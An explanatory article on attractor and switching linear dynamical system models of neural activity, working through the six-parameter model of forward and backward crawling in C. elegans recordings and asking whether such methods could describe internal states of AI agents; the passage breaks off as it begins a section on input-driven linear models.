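# Attractor and switching models of neural activity: from C. elegans recordings to the internal states of AI agents

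## State space, attractors and switching models

Attractor and switching models describe the activity of a nervous system as movement among a small number of stable states, with activity staying in each state for a while before passing to another. In the much-studied roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a model with only a handful of parameters treats crawling forward and crawling backward as two stable states and reproduces the switches between them. Like a nervous system, an artificial neural network is a large set of units whose activity changes from moment to moment. Could an equally small model show which of a few internal states a trained AI agent is in, what it will probably do next, and what would push it into a different state?

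*C. elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long, and the adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. Each neuron has a name and sits in nearly the same place in every animal, and biologists have mapped the connections between them (the connectome). To record activity, researchers breed worms whose neurons make a protein that glows when it binds calcium. Calcium flows into a neuron when it becomes active, so a microscope that tracks the brightness of each cell gives an indirect, slightly delayed record of most of the nervous system at once. According to the survey in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), only the worm and the zebrafish allowed almost complete recording neuron by neuron.

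Knowing the worm's wiring is not enough to understand how it works. David Dalrymple (davidad) left AI research to simulate the whole animal, and announced the move in *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience* (2012). In forum comments, he compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with every component symbol erased and only the wires left. To learn what the components do, he wanted to disturb individual neurons thousands of times, record how the network responded, and use a statistical model to choose the next disturbance. He put the odds of a complete functional simulation by the start of 2020 at 99.8%. In October 2021, a post was titled "Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years".

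Around 2020, Dalrymple commented on *AIRCS Workshop*, another writer's account of a workshop on AI risk. He had little confidence that the techniques neuroscientists use on worms and zebrafish would help interpret an AI system's decisions or motives, but he found it plausible enough to consider such research weakly good for AI safety.

Mineault and colleagues are more hopeful. They want researchers to bring dynamical systems analysis, among other methods, from neuroscience into AI interpretability, the study of how a network's insides produce its outputs. They say the field has seldom applied it. Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe (2025), in *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments*, argue that the same mathematics offers a common language for analysing AI models and comparing them with brains. Earlier, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative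 Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, proposed realistic simulations of the worm, the fruit fly and the zebrafish as platforms for research on AI algorithms and architectures. These hopes conflict with Dalrymple's doubt less than they seem to, because he doubted that anyone would get as far as motives, and a shared mathematical language would not guarantee that.

### A ball in two valleys

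The terms in this section come from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time according to a rule. In a state space, a single point represents the activity of every unit at one moment. The state space for the worm's full nervous system has 302 dimensions, one per neuron. As activity changes, the point traces a path.

One dimension is enough for most of the ideas. Picture a ball in a landscape with two valleys and a hill between them, on ground so sticky that the ball never gathers speed and simply creeps downhill at a rate equal to the slope. If the height at position x is x⁴/4 − x²/2, the rule of motion is

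dx/dt = x − x³.

The ball stays put at the fixed points, where the right-hand side is zero: x = −1, x = 0 and x = 1. The fixed points at −1 and 1 are the valley floors. A ball pushed slightly away from either one creeps back, so both are stable, and they are called attractors because nearby states move towards them. The fixed point at 0 is the hilltop. A ball balanced exactly there would stay, but any displacement grows.

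Adding a second dimension, y, with the rule dy/dt = −y turns the hilltop into a mountain pass. A ball on the ridge slides along y towards the pass, but any displacement along x sends it down into one of the two valleys. A fixed point like this, which attracts along some directions and repels along others, is called a saddle. The ridge through this saddle is the border between the two attractors.

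A ball that only creeps downhill can never return to a height it has left, so this landscape cannot describe the repeating motion seen in many real systems. A pendulum clock, for example, settles into the same swing after a small push or a large one, because its mechanism adds energy to weak swings and friction drains energy from strong ones. In state space, that swing is an isolated closed loop called a limit cycle, and nearby paths spiral toward it.

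A state space with more than three dimensions can't be drawn, so we calculate the stability of a fixed point from the Jacobian. This is a table of derivatives whose entry in row i and column j gives how much unit i's rate of change shifts when unit j rises slightly. At a fixed point, the table's eigenvectors are the directions along which small displacements grow or shrink without turning, and its eigenvalues are the rates. For the landscape with two valleys, the Jacobian has 1 − 3x² and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. On either valley floor the eigenvalues are −2 and −1, both negative, so every small displacement dies away. At the pass they are 1 and −1, and the opposite signs make it a saddle. If the eigenvalues are complex, the path spirals inward when their real part is negative and outward when it is positive. *A Differential Manifold Perspective and Universality Analysis of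 Continuous Attractors* (2025) bases a general treatment of attractors on this eigenvalue test.

Along a direction with an eigenvalue of zero, the system is neither pulled back nor pushed away, so it can rest at any point. A line of these resting points that attracts nearby states from the sides can therefore store a quantity that varies smoothly. Durstewitz and colleagues give eye position as an example. Fish and mammals can hold their eyes at an arbitrary angle, and nearly continuous sets of stable firing rates seem to support this.

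Artificial networks update in steps, which changes the threshold for stability. If the ball moves in time steps of 0.1, the rule becomes xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.1(xₜ − xₜ³). Each step multiplies a small displacement from a valley floor by 0.8 and a small displacement from the hilltop by 1.1. In a stepped system, a fixed point is stable when every eigenvalue has a size below 1.

Random kicks can make the ball change valleys. It stays in one valley for a long time, and occasionally a run of kicks carries it over the hill. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) applies this picture to language models, with clusters of activity as the valleys. A control signal can also move the ball. Adding an input u to the equation, so that dx/dt = x − x³ + u, tilts the landscape. Once u passes about 0.385, the left valley disappears and a ball resting there creeps to the right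 valley, where it remains after the signal stops. The small worm model also combines a cubic rule with control signals. A change in the layout of the state space, such as the loss of a valley, is called a bifurcation. *C. elegans* may switch in a similar way. *Low-dimensional functionality of complex network dynamics* (2013) reports a simulation based on the worm's wiring, in which stimulating the touch-sensitive PLM neurons drove the network through a bifurcation into a simple pattern of activity associated with crawling forward.

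A long pause in a recording is weak evidence for a stable state, because activity can also slow down where a stable state used to be. In the tilted landscape, when u is 0.4, just past the threshold, the left valley has gone. The ball still slows to a speed of about 0.015 where the valley was, compared with 0.4 by the time it reaches x = 0. Durstewitz and colleagues call such remnants ghost attractors, and report activity in the rat anterior cingulate cortex that fits a chain of them, with paths slowing down as the animal reaches a decision point.

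### From a recording to a switching model

With the ball, the rule came first and the paths followed. A recording supplies only paths, and the rule is what researchers want.

Researchers usually begin by reducing the number of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in state space along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If two neurons always brighten and dim together, one direction can describe both. The variance explained is the variance along the directions kept, divided by the total variance. Carson and Reisizadeh applied PCA to the internal activity of eight language models, most of which have state spaces of more than 2,000 dimensions. Keeping only 40 directions greatly compressed the data but lost about half the variance. PCA ranks directions by how much activity varies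 along them, but a direction with little variation can still matter for behaviour, because a small signal can control a larger one.

The next step is to model how activity moves through the reduced space. A hidden Markov model assumes that the system is always in one of a few discrete states that can't be observed directly. Each state produces data with its own typical values, and a transition matrix gives the probability of staying in a state or moving to any other. If the probability of staying is 0.95 per step, an average visit lasts 20 steps. The model describes switching between states but not movement within them, because given the hidden state, each observation is drawn independently of the previous one.

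A linear dynamical system does the opposite. It has movement and no switching:

zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + b + noise,

where z is the position in the reduced space, A is a matrix and b a constant push. It is quick to fit, and the eigenvalues of A show at once whether the motion decays, grows or turns. But it cannot represent two valleys. Setting zₜ₊₁ equal to zₜ and leaving out the noise gives a single solution, z = (I − A)⁻¹b, where I is the identity matrix (the exception is a matrix with an eigenvalue of exactly 1). One linear rule has one fixed point, however much data goes into it.

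The switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) joins the two models. A hidden discrete variable s selects which linear rule applies:

zₜ₊₁ = Aₛzₜ + bₛ + noise,

and a transition matrix governs how s changes from one step to the next. Each value of s is a regime. The ball shows why this works. Close to the right valley floor its stepped rule is very nearly 0.8x + 0.2, which has its fixed point at 1, and close to the left floor it is nearly 0.8x − 0.2, with its fixed point at −1. Two straight-line rules and a switch stand in for a curve.

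In the basic SLDS, the probability of switching regime does not depend on position, so a ball at the bottom of a valley is as likely to switch as one near the top of the hill. In the recurrent version, this probability depends on z as well as on the current regime. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the recurrent version as an approximation to a curved landscape by linear pieces, and traces a family of later models of communication between brain areas back to it.

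Researchers also have to choose the number of regimes. Adding regimes lets the model follow more complicated motion, but *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) points out that each one adds parameters and makes the model harder to interpret. Researchers often choose the number using a score that rewards fit and penalises parameters, which is how Carson and Reisizadeh arrived at four. A procedure set to find four regimes will return four, so it helps to state beforehand what makes a regime count as real. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) requires a regime to persist over time, govern how the activity evolves, and be identifiable from the activity itself.

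A regime can meet all of those conditions without being an attractor. The matrix Aₛ may have an eigenvalue larger than 1, in which case activity moves away from the regime's fixed point. Or the fixed point may be stable under the regime's own dynamics but lie in a part of the space where a different regime is always in force, so activity moves toward it but switches regime before reaching it. Calling a regime a stable state therefore requires checking both the eigenvalues of Aₛ and the location of the fixed point.

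The usual score for such models is the one-step R², the share of variance in the next state that the model predicts from the present one. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that always gives the average scores 0. On paths not used for fitting, Carson and Reisizadeh's switching model scored about 0.68, against about 0.51 for a single linear rule. The difference between these scores is more informative than either score alone, because even a trivial model can score well on a slowly changing signal. For example, if a signal keeps 95% of its value at each step and receives a little noise, the correct rule scores about 0.90, but a forecast that simply repeats the present value, and so contains no dynamics, scores about the same.

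A model with a good one-step score can also be wrong over long runs, because small errors in A, repeated over hundreds of steps, can turn a stable state into an unstable one. One further check is to let the fitted model run on its own and see whether it keeps visiting the same states for about the same lengths of time. Another is a perturbation test, which changes the system's activity directly and checks whether the system responds as the fitted model predicts. Dalrymple wanted to run this test on thousands of worms.

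### What to treat as the state of an AI agent

Applying these tools to an artificial network requires choosing which numbers make up the state and what counts as a time step, both of which the worm's biology largely determines in recordings of its neurons.

The state and the time scale are easy to identify for game-playing agents with a recurrent policy. A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action, and a recurrent policy has a hidden state, a list of numbers carried from one time step to the next. The hidden state is the point in state space, and the time steps are those of the game. New observations keep changing how the hidden state evolves, so a fixed point exists only relative to an observation held constant.

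Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector for each token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, and some layers use an operation called attention to draw in information from earlier tokens. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer and reads back as it continues. For this kind of reasoning, *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* treats the residual stream at the last token of each sentence as the state and each sentence as one step.

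The vector at the end of a sentence is a reasonable but incomplete choice of state. A state-space model requires the current state to contain everything that bears on the next one. This vector does not, because the transformer can also use attention to look back at every earlier token, and the gap grows with the length of the text. Mineault and colleagues had this kind of difficulty in mind when they cautioned that transformers lack a natural state-space interpretation and that some of neuroscience's best tools assume recurrence. Calcium recordings have a related gap, because brightness omits the worm's posture and most of its chemical signalling.

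The layers of a model can also be treated as time steps. In an ordinary transformer, every layer has its own weights, so the rule that updates the activity changes at each step and the idea of a fixed point becomes much less useful. A looped language model applies the same block of layers repeatedly before it gives an output. Because the rule stays the same from pass to pass, it makes sense to ask whether the activity settles.

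### Two senses of transfer

"Does the worm model transfer?" can mean two things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other.

The method transfers to an artificial network if the same kind of model, refitted to that network, predicts and explains its activity. Whether the finding transfers depends on whether the network really has a few attractors matched to behaviours, as the worm does according to the model. The method can succeed even when the finding is false. For example, if a network's only attractor is a limit cycle, an SLDS with four regimes can divide the loop into four nearly straight arcs and achieve an excellent one-step R², even though the network has no stable resting state. The method could also miss behaviour-matched attractors that do exist, if they differ only along low-variance directions that PCA discards, or if the network packs many overlapping features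 into the same units.

The parameters fitted to the worm should not carry over to an AI agent. They describe changes in fluorescence per second along directions made up of particular named neurons, and an artificial network has no counterpart to a neuron such as AVA, which helps to drive backward crawling. The model has to be fitted again using the agent's own activity.

*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) recounts that Hopfield analysed artificial recurrent networks as systems with attractor states in 1982, and that Sussillo and Barak interpreted trained networks in 2013 by locating the fixed points and slow regions around which the networks organise computation. Findings for language models are in dispute. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that properties central to neuroscience also characterise regimes in these models, including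 metastable coordination, in which activity holds a pattern for a time and then leaves it. *The Geometry of Thought* reports that activity in transformers oscillates rather than flowing smoothly towards attractors, possibly because layers that gather information alternate with layers that transform it. Both could be right, because metastable activity can occur without any true attractor, as the ball in the vanished valley shows.

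Artificial networks have one large advantage over the worm because researchers can access every weight. A biologist who fits a model with two stable states to a recording must still infer that the animal has them too. With an artificial network, a researcher can search for the fixed points of the network's equations and compute the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each one. The researcher can then set the activity to any value and watch where it goes.

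## The six-parameter model of forward and backward crawling

Much of the case for two stable states in the worm is based on five recordings that Kato, Kaplan and colleagues described in *Global Brain Dynamics Embed the Motor Command Sequence of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2015). They paralysed each worm with a drug, held it in a narrow channel without food and in steady 21% oxygen, and imaged calcium fluorescence in its head for 18 minutes, scanning the whole volume about 2.85 times a second. They detected between 107 and 131 neurons per worm, 55% to 67% of those expected in the region, and identified most of the active ones by name. The neurons kept switching even though the worms couldn't move and their surroundings didn't change.

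Kato and colleagues ran PCA on the rate at which each neuron's brightness changed, after a de-noising step that preserves sudden jumps. They preferred this to PCA on brightness because the paths were better organised. Adding up the rates over time recovers the levels, and the first component then looks like an irregular square wave, with long plateaus, long troughs and fast changes between them. Two groups of neurons with opposite weights produce this wave. One includes AVA, which promotes backward crawling, and the other includes AVB, which promotes forward crawling. The first three components accounted for 65% of the variance. *Nested Neuronal Dynamics Orchestrate a Behavioral Hierarchy across Timescales*, from the same laboratory, reports very similar activity when the imaging also covers the nerve cord and the tail.

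A paralysed worm can't crawl, so Kato and colleagues inferred the behavioural labels from its neural activity. To learn which activity went with which behaviour, they first imaged selected neurons in freely crawling worms while an infrared camera filmed the animals. In the neuron RIM, calcium rose only during reversals (bouts of backward crawling), and they detected a rise in about 90% of reversals. In the neuron SMDV, calcium rose when a worm ended a reversal by turning towards its belly, but stayed flat when it turned towards its back.

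This dictionary translates the paralysed worms' neural activity into behaviour labels, timed by one neuron, the left AVA. Low AVA activity is labelled as forward crawling, a rise as the start of a reversal, a sustained high as a sustained reversal, and a fall as a turn before forward crawling resumes. The order in which other neurons became active split the rises into two kinds, with no known difference in behaviour, and the falls into ventral and dorsal turns. A slow-forward state, identified from the neuron RIB, brings the number of labels to seven. The five recordings contain 121 rises and 123 falls, or one change of direction about every 22 seconds.

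### A ball with momentum

Morrison, Fieseler and Kutz (2021), in *Nonlinear Control in the Nematode C. elegans*, reduced each of these recordings to two components, subtracted the slow drift that comes from bleaching of the glowing protein, and modelled the rest with a pair of equations:

x′ = y

y′ = −(x + 1)(x − β)(x − 1) + γy + u(t)

The model adds random noise of size σ to both equations, where x is the first component and y is the second. The cubic is zero at x = −1, β and 1, so when u = 0 the model has fixed points only at those values of x. The point at x = −1 represents sustained reversal, and the point at x = 1 represents forward crawling. Morrison and colleagues chose a cubic with two stable states because they had seen two clusters in the recordings. The fit can adjust how stable each state is, but it could not have produced one stable state or three.

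When β is 0, the cubic becomes x − x³, which is the slope of the two-valley landscape in the previous section. The slope now sets the ball's acceleration instead of its speed, so the ball has momentum. Its speed is y, and γ, which is negative, acts as friction.

The parameter β is the position of the pass between the valleys. Moving the pass towards the forward valley makes that valley shallower and the reversal valley deeper. At β = 0, both valley floors lie 0.25 below the pass. At β = 0.11, roughly the fitted value, the reversal floor lies 0.33 below it and the forward floor lies 0.18 below it.

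The control signal u(t) is zero when the label is forward, slow forward or sustained reversal. It takes one positive value during both kinds of turn and one negative value during both kinds of rise. The model's six parameters are these two pulse strengths, β, γ, σ and a factor dt that matches model time to the interval between images.

To fit the parameters, Morrison and colleagues ran the model alongside each recording and measured the difference between x and the recorded first component at every moment. They tried random parameter values until the model reproduced most of the worm's transitions, then refined those values with a standard minimiser for more than 200 further iterations.

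| | β | γ | σ | u during turns | u during rises | dt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm 1 | 0.111 | −1.50 | 0.057 | 0.50 | −0.75 | 0.29 |
| Worm 2 | 0.112 | −1.53 | 0.058 | 0.51 | −0.72 | 0.30 |
| Worm 3 | 0.111 | −1.53 | 0.058 | 0.53 | −0.75 | 0.30 |
| Worm 4 | 0.114 | −1.48 | 0.059 | 0.51 | −0.73 | 0.30 |
| Worm 5 | 0.109 | −1.51 | 0.060 | 0.54 | −0.77 | 0.29 |
| Starting value | 0.1 | −1.5 | 0.06 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.3 |

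The five worms' fitted parameters may be similar because of where the minimiser started, rather than because the worms share one design. It started from the values in the bottom row, and no parameter ended more than 14% away from them. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may miss the best solution, and a different starting point might have led to a different cluster of values. This matters most for β, because they take β ≈ 0.1 to mean that the reversal state is more stable than the forward state. But β was already 0.1 when the minimiser started, and the random search that produced this value was only required to reproduce most of the transitions.

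The value of σ is even less informative. The fit favors parameters that keep x close to the recording from moment to moment, but the model's random fluctuations should not be expected to coincide with the worm's, so the size of the error is a poor measure of how noisy the worm is.

### Worm 5 worked through

Take β = 0.11 and γ = −1.51. The Jacobian of the two equations has the rows (0, 1) and (s, γ), where s = 1 + 2βx − 3x² is the slope of the cubic at x. Its eigenvalues λ solve

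λ² − γλ − s = 0.

| Fixed point | s | Eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 (reversal) | −2.22 | −0.755 ± 1.28i | stable, spiralling in |
| x = 0.11 (the pass) | 0.99 | 0.49 and −2.00 | saddle |
| x = 1 (forward) | −1.78 | −0.755 ± 1.10i | stable, spiralling in |

The real parts of the eigenvalues are equal at the two valley floors because friction alone sets them. The difference in stability between the valleys appears in their depth and in how hard a push it takes to leave them. The spirals are barely visible because a small displacement shrinks by about 97% in one turn around the reversal state and by slightly more around the forward state.

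A constant input u shifts the whole cubic up or down, which tilts the landscape. Between the reversal state and the pass, the cubic's lowest value is −0.46, at x ≈ −0.54. When u exceeds 0.46, the curve no longer reaches zero there, so the reversal state disappears. Between the pass and the forward state, the cubic's highest value is 0.31, at x ≈ 0.62, so the forward state disappears when u falls below −0.31.

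The fitted pulses are 0.54 and −0.77. Both are past their thresholds, so each removes the valley the ball is in, and the ball has to switch if the pulse lasts long enough. Both pulses are past their thresholds in all five worms. The margin is smallest in worm 1, where the turning pulse is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.46.

The switch is slow when the pulse is only slightly stronger than the minimum needed. Integrating the equations for worm 5 without noise shows that the pulse of 0.54 must last about 9.5 units of model time before the ball will continue to the forward valley by itself. The ball spends most of that time moving slowly through the region where the reversal valley was before the pulse removed it. The pulse of −0.77 needs less than 3 units. If dt is the model time from one image to the next, these durations are roughly 11 seconds and 3 seconds. Morrison and colleagues explain the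 difference in pulse strength by the durations of the worm's own switches. Its switches into reversal are shorter than its turns, so the model needs a stronger push to finish them in time.

In the fitted model, the random kicks are far too weak to cause the switching on their own. They make x jitter around the forward state by about 0.06 or 0.07, while the saddle is 0.89 away. With u switched off, x would stay near the forward state for longer than a worm could be recorded under a microscope.

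### Where the switch times come from

So practically every switch in the fitted model comes from u(t). The behavioural labels, which come from AVA, set the times at which u turns on and off. AVA also has one of the largest weights in the first component, the signal that x has to match. In effect, Morrison and colleagues take the start and end of every switch from a neuron that makes up a good part of that signal, and the equations fill in the path between.

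The model therefore reproduces switches without predicting any. Morrison and colleagues report near-zero error during the stable states and take this as a sign that the model makes most of the transitions successfully. It does, but given the same labels, a rule with no dynamics would also put the state in the right valley at nearly the right times. Such a rule would set the state to 1 when a turn begins, set it to −1 when a rise begins, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

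Unlike a single linear model, these equations can hold either behaviour without continued input. Between pulses u is zero, sometimes for a long while, and x stays where the last pulse left it. A single linear rule has only one fixed point, so x would slide back from at least one of the two behaviours as soon as the pulse ended. Morrison and colleagues make this comparison with an earlier controlled linear model of the worm, in which every behaviour but one is long-lived rather than stable. Their own model shows that two stable states and brief pulses are enough to imitate the first component, but not whether the worm works that way.

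To make the model predictive, someone would have to find u(t) in the neural activity before the switch. One candidate is the change that Kato and colleagues saw in freely crawling worms, where AIB began to rise, and AVB and RIB began to fall, about a second before a reversal started. Morrison and colleagues suspect that the fast control signals may be in the higher components, which they left out of the model.

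A successful u(t) would also need a memory of the preceding turn. Kato and colleagues found that activity during a turn partly predicts which kind of rise comes next, even though the worm crawls forward in between. The ball can't carry that information through forward crawling, because its momentum fades within a few seconds of settling in the forward valley, and every arrival then looks the same.

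### Changing β alone

Morrison and colleagues focus mostly on the effects of varying β. Immobilised worms sometimes go through a reversal bout, in which activity repeatedly leaves the reversal state, reaches the forward region and falls back. In the model, raising β makes the forward valley shallower. At β = 0.6, its floor is only 0.02 below the pass. Pulses still push the ball towards forward crawling, but it soon drops back into reversal.

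Morrison and colleagues propose the same explanation for an effect of oxygen, using brain recordings from *Energy Scarcity Promotes a Brain-wide Sleep State Modulated by Insulin Signaling* (Skora, Mende and Zimmer, 2018). In 10% oxygen, which they call the preferred level, activity stayed in the forward region. In 21% oxygen, which they call aversive, activity visited that region only briefly. The distributions averaged over ten worms resemble the model's at low β and high β, respectively. The idea is appealing because a single parameter could account for two behaviours that nobody had connected.

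The forward state exists whenever β is a real number between −1 and 1, however shallow its valley. In the most extreme simulation Morrison and colleagues show, the forward state is gone. To remove it, they had to make both β and the root at 1 complex, which changes two of the cubic's three roots rather than one.

Raising β also deepens the reversal valley, which causes a bigger problem. At β = 0.6, a constant push must exceed 0.84 to remove the reversal state. The fitted turning pulse of 0.54 would leave the ball in that valley, so the model would produce no attempts at forward crawling, not even failed ones. The threshold exceeds that pulse once β rises above about 0.21. Morrison and colleagues drove these simulations with randomly generated control signals, so the fitted pulses did not constrain them. A worm in a reversal bout would need both a higher β and stronger pulses.

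A change in how often the pulses arrive would have much of the same effect. If the push towards reversal comes sooner after each turn, the ball spends less time in the forward valley, even if the landscape stays the same. Morrison and colleagues suggest that changes in the onsets and strengths of the pulses might explain the switch between roaming, when worms seldom reverse, and dwelling, when they reverse often. We can't tell from how long activity spends in each region whether the landscape or the pulses changed.

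There is some evidence on the oxygen case, and it leans towards the pulses. Kato and colleagues switched paralysed worms between 4% and 21% oxygen every 30 seconds. Reversal activity became more likely at 21% and less likely at 4%, but apart from some change in the amplitude of the first component, the paths kept the same layout. If oxygen had reshaped the landscape, the layout is where one would expect to see it. (The levels differ from those in the recordings that Morrison and colleagues used, so this is suggestive at best.)

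Calling 10% oxygen "preferred" is also questionable, because worms respond to it differently depending on how hungry they are. Skora and colleagues tested groups of freely crawling worms at different stages of hunger. Well-fed worms slowed only briefly when oxygen dropped from 21% to 10%. Worms that had gone an hour without food travelled long distances at 21%, but at 10% they slowed down and reversed more, the opposite of what a more stable forward state should produce. After 16 hours without food, some worms stopped moving until the oxygen rose again. These worms were crawling, not paralysed, but any attempt to match oxygen to β will have to include hunger as well.

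### The proposed experiments

Morrison and colleagues suggest that β may correspond to one or more neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons behave. If so, holding neuromodulator levels steady should abolish reversal bouts. They also propose tests with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. Some of the neurons active in forward crawling (AVB and RIB) or at the end of reversals (SMDD, SMDV and RIV) might start the forward state, while others keep it stable. Activating only the neurons that start it should produce a failed attempt at forward crawling, like those in a reversal bout. Silencing the neurons that keep it stable should prevent the worm from reaching the forward state.

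No one seems to have published an experiment designed to test these predictions. The closest optogenetic work is *Flexible motor sequence generation during stereotyped escape responses* (2020), published a few months before the model appeared in a journal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues silenced and activated several of the same neurons to study how worms back away from a touch or from heat and then turn.

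RIB behaves partly like a stabiliser of forward crawling. When Wang and colleagues silenced it during an escape, reversals lasted much longer and direct switches from reversal to forward crawling became rare. But when they silenced it during forward crawling, the worms paused. In the model, losing the stable forward state leads to reversal, because there is no third state in which the worm could stop. Strongly activating RIB during forward crawling reliably triggered a turn instead of keeping the worm in the forward state.

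The result for the turning neurons is clearer. Silencing RIV together with the neighbouring SAA and SMB neurons lengthened reversals, and after the researchers destroyed these cells, some reversals approached 30 seconds. The worms still switched directly from reversal to forward crawling at about the normal rate, so if RIV is a stabiliser, it isn't an essential one.

The same experiment contains the best evidence for two attractors. In intact worms, a reversal becomes more likely to end in a turn the longer it lasts. Without the turning neurons, longer reversals ended at a rate that did not depend on how long they had lasted, as spontaneous forward runs do even in intact worms. One would expect this pattern from a system that switches at random between two stable states. But it differs from the model Morrison and colleagues fitted, in which noise almost never causes a switch, and reversals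 show it only after the removal of a part of the circuit that an intact worm uses all the time.

*Behavioral control by depolarized and hyperpolarized states of an integrating neuron* reports that RIM stabilises both reversals and forward runs. When RIM is active, it lengthens reversals by releasing glutamate and tyramine, and when it is inactive, it lengthens forward runs through its direct electrical connections to other cells. Changing β can't reproduce this, because it always makes one state more stable and the other less stable. Multiplying the whole cubic by a number greater than 1 would deepen both valleys. The general form that Morrison and colleagues start from includes such a multiplier, but they fix it at 1 in the worm model. RIM's effect looks more like a change in this multiplier than a change in β.

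### What the model leaves out

Morrison and colleagues kept two components, which account for only 18% to 23% of the variance in each recording, so their model does not describe roughly four-fifths of the variation. Kato and colleagues got 65% from three components of the same worms' activity, and their de-noising step probably accounts for much of the gap. How many dimensions are needed to describe the worm's activity is a separate dispute.

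The fit uses only the first of the two components, x. The equation x′ = y requires the second component, y, to be the rate of change of x, apart from noise. This is a strong claim about the worm and would have been easy to check, but the fitting procedure never compares y with anything. The effect is visible in the error, which is small while the worm stays in one state and jumps during the transitions, when the shape of the path depends most on y.

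In the model, dorsal and ventral turns also follow the same path, as do the two kinds of rise. Morrison and colleagues point out that the two turns are mutually exclusive in the worm's muscles, because it can't bend both ways at once, but the first two components do not clearly separate them.

They accept all this because they wanted a model small enough to understand, with the fewest dimensions and parameters that could represent two stable behaviours, variable paths between them, and control signals that destabilise each behaviour in turn. Two components were the minimum that showed both the clusters and the variety of the paths. More components would have captured more variance but required more parameters. They chose a cubic because a polynomial can approximate a more complicated curve, and did not try to derive it from the connectome or the properties of single neurons. (*Fixed Point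 Attractor Theory Bridges Structure and Function in C. elegans* partly does this, using a model circuit of ten neurons with forward, reversal and sleep fixed points.) They also say that the components they dropped almost certainly contain important activity, and that PCA may be the wrong way to choose the directions.

These are reasonable terms for a first model, and most of the omissions could be repaired by adding to it. The reversal state is harder to repair. Kato and colleagues found that the long plateau in AVA, RIM and their partners, which defines the sustained reversal, is missing in worms that can move. These worms reverse while the activity of these neurons is still rising. Physical restraint was enough to produce the plateau in RIM, even without the drug. In the model, a rise is a transition, with u switched on, and x = −1 is the plateau. An ordinary worm therefore crawls backward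 during the transition, where the model fits worst, and the model's stable reversal state occurs mainly when a worm tries to back up and can't.

Silencing AVA supports the same conclusion. Kato and colleagues gave worms a gene that lets histamine shut AVA down. With AVA silenced, freely moving worms stopped reversing, but in immobilised worms the rest of the brain kept cycling much as before, with shorter plateaus. The activity that the model summarises doesn't depend on AVA, the neuron that supplied its labels, although the length of the sustained reversal partly does.

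Kato and colleagues described a loop rather than two valleys. Activity always runs around it in the same direction, with two alternative branches into reversal and two out of it. Paths within a branch stay close together, at an average distance of about a tenth of the loop's width. The same laboratory did describe a fixed-point attractor, but in sleep. *A global brain state underlies C. elegans sleep behavior* (Nichols, Eichler and colleagues, 2017) reports that the moving activity converges towards one as the worm falls asleep. A loop on which activity slows down in two places would also produce long plateaus and troughs, but without a stable state at either, and activity would keep going around it even without u(t).

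## Rival models of the same worm recordings

Modellers have repeatedly used Kato and colleagues' recordings of five immobilised worms, but they disagree about what forward and backward crawling are. The six-parameter model treats them as two valleys. Other models treat them as stretches of a loop, regimes with separate rules, saddles that activity lingers near, or positions where an input holds the activity.

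Most of the studies start from the same recordings, so much of their disagreement must come from the models. But they don't all use the same data from those recordings. One model uses 14 neurons per worm and another about 100, one uses a single worm, and one uses only published statistics.

### Eight regimes and a switch that depends on position

The hierarchical recurrent SLDS, published in 2019, is the closest of these models to the switching models described earlier. Its developers pooled the 59 neurons that had been named in at least one of the five worms, treated a neuron absent from a recording as missing data, and summarised the activity as a position z with far fewer dimensions. The probability that regime k comes after regime j is proportional to

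exp(Wⱼₖ + rₖ · zₜ),

where the W weights depend on the current regime and the r weights on the current position. If every r is zero, position has no effect and the model is an ordinary SLDS. For the ball in two valleys, large and opposite r weights would make a change of regime almost certain as the ball crossed the hilltop. The fitted worm model behaves in much the same way. In many places the probability of staying in the regime is close to 1, and it drops near a boundary.

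The position weights matter most when the model runs on its own. In an 18-minute simulation, the version without them switches erratically and often sends the activity to values no worm shows. With them, the simulated paths look like the recorded ones, although the developers judged this by eye.

The model is hierarchical because each worm has its own copy of the rules, and the fit penalises copies that differ from the average worm. The likelihood of held-out data rose as the number of regimes increased from two to eight, then fell. Without the shared average, the best number was 14, and that larger model still did worse on held-out data than the hierarchical model with eight. It had split one behaviour into different regimes in different worms. Even the eight-regime model is large. If z had ten dimensions, its linear rules would need 880 numbers, not counting each worm's departures from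 them.

In three of the eight regimes, activity converges on a point. Two of these regimes belong to forward crawling and one to sustained reversal, which is roughly what the six-parameter model assumes. But activity leaves each point when the model changes regime, so the points are not necessarily attractors. In most of the other regimes, activity moves between these points. Two correspond to the ventral and dorsal turns, and they agree well with Kato and colleagues' labels. That agreement is weak evidence for the dynamics, however, because simple mixture models, which ignore the order of the images, matched the labels about as well.

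The developers also fitted 44 worms from Nichols and colleagues' sleep study, this time with 12 regimes and with oxygen as an input. More oxygen mainly made reversals more likely to start. In this model, oxygen could alter only the switching probabilities, not the rules within a regime, so the fit could not detect a change in the landscape of the six-parameter model. The result seems to support the idea that oxygen changes the timing of the six-parameter model's pulses, but it can't show whether oxygen leaves the landscape alone.

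### Behaviours that depend on an input

Fieseler, Zimmer and Kutz, in *Unsupervised learning of control signals and their encodings in C. elegans* (2020), replaced the patchwork of local rules with a single linear rule for the whole state space:

zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Buₜ.

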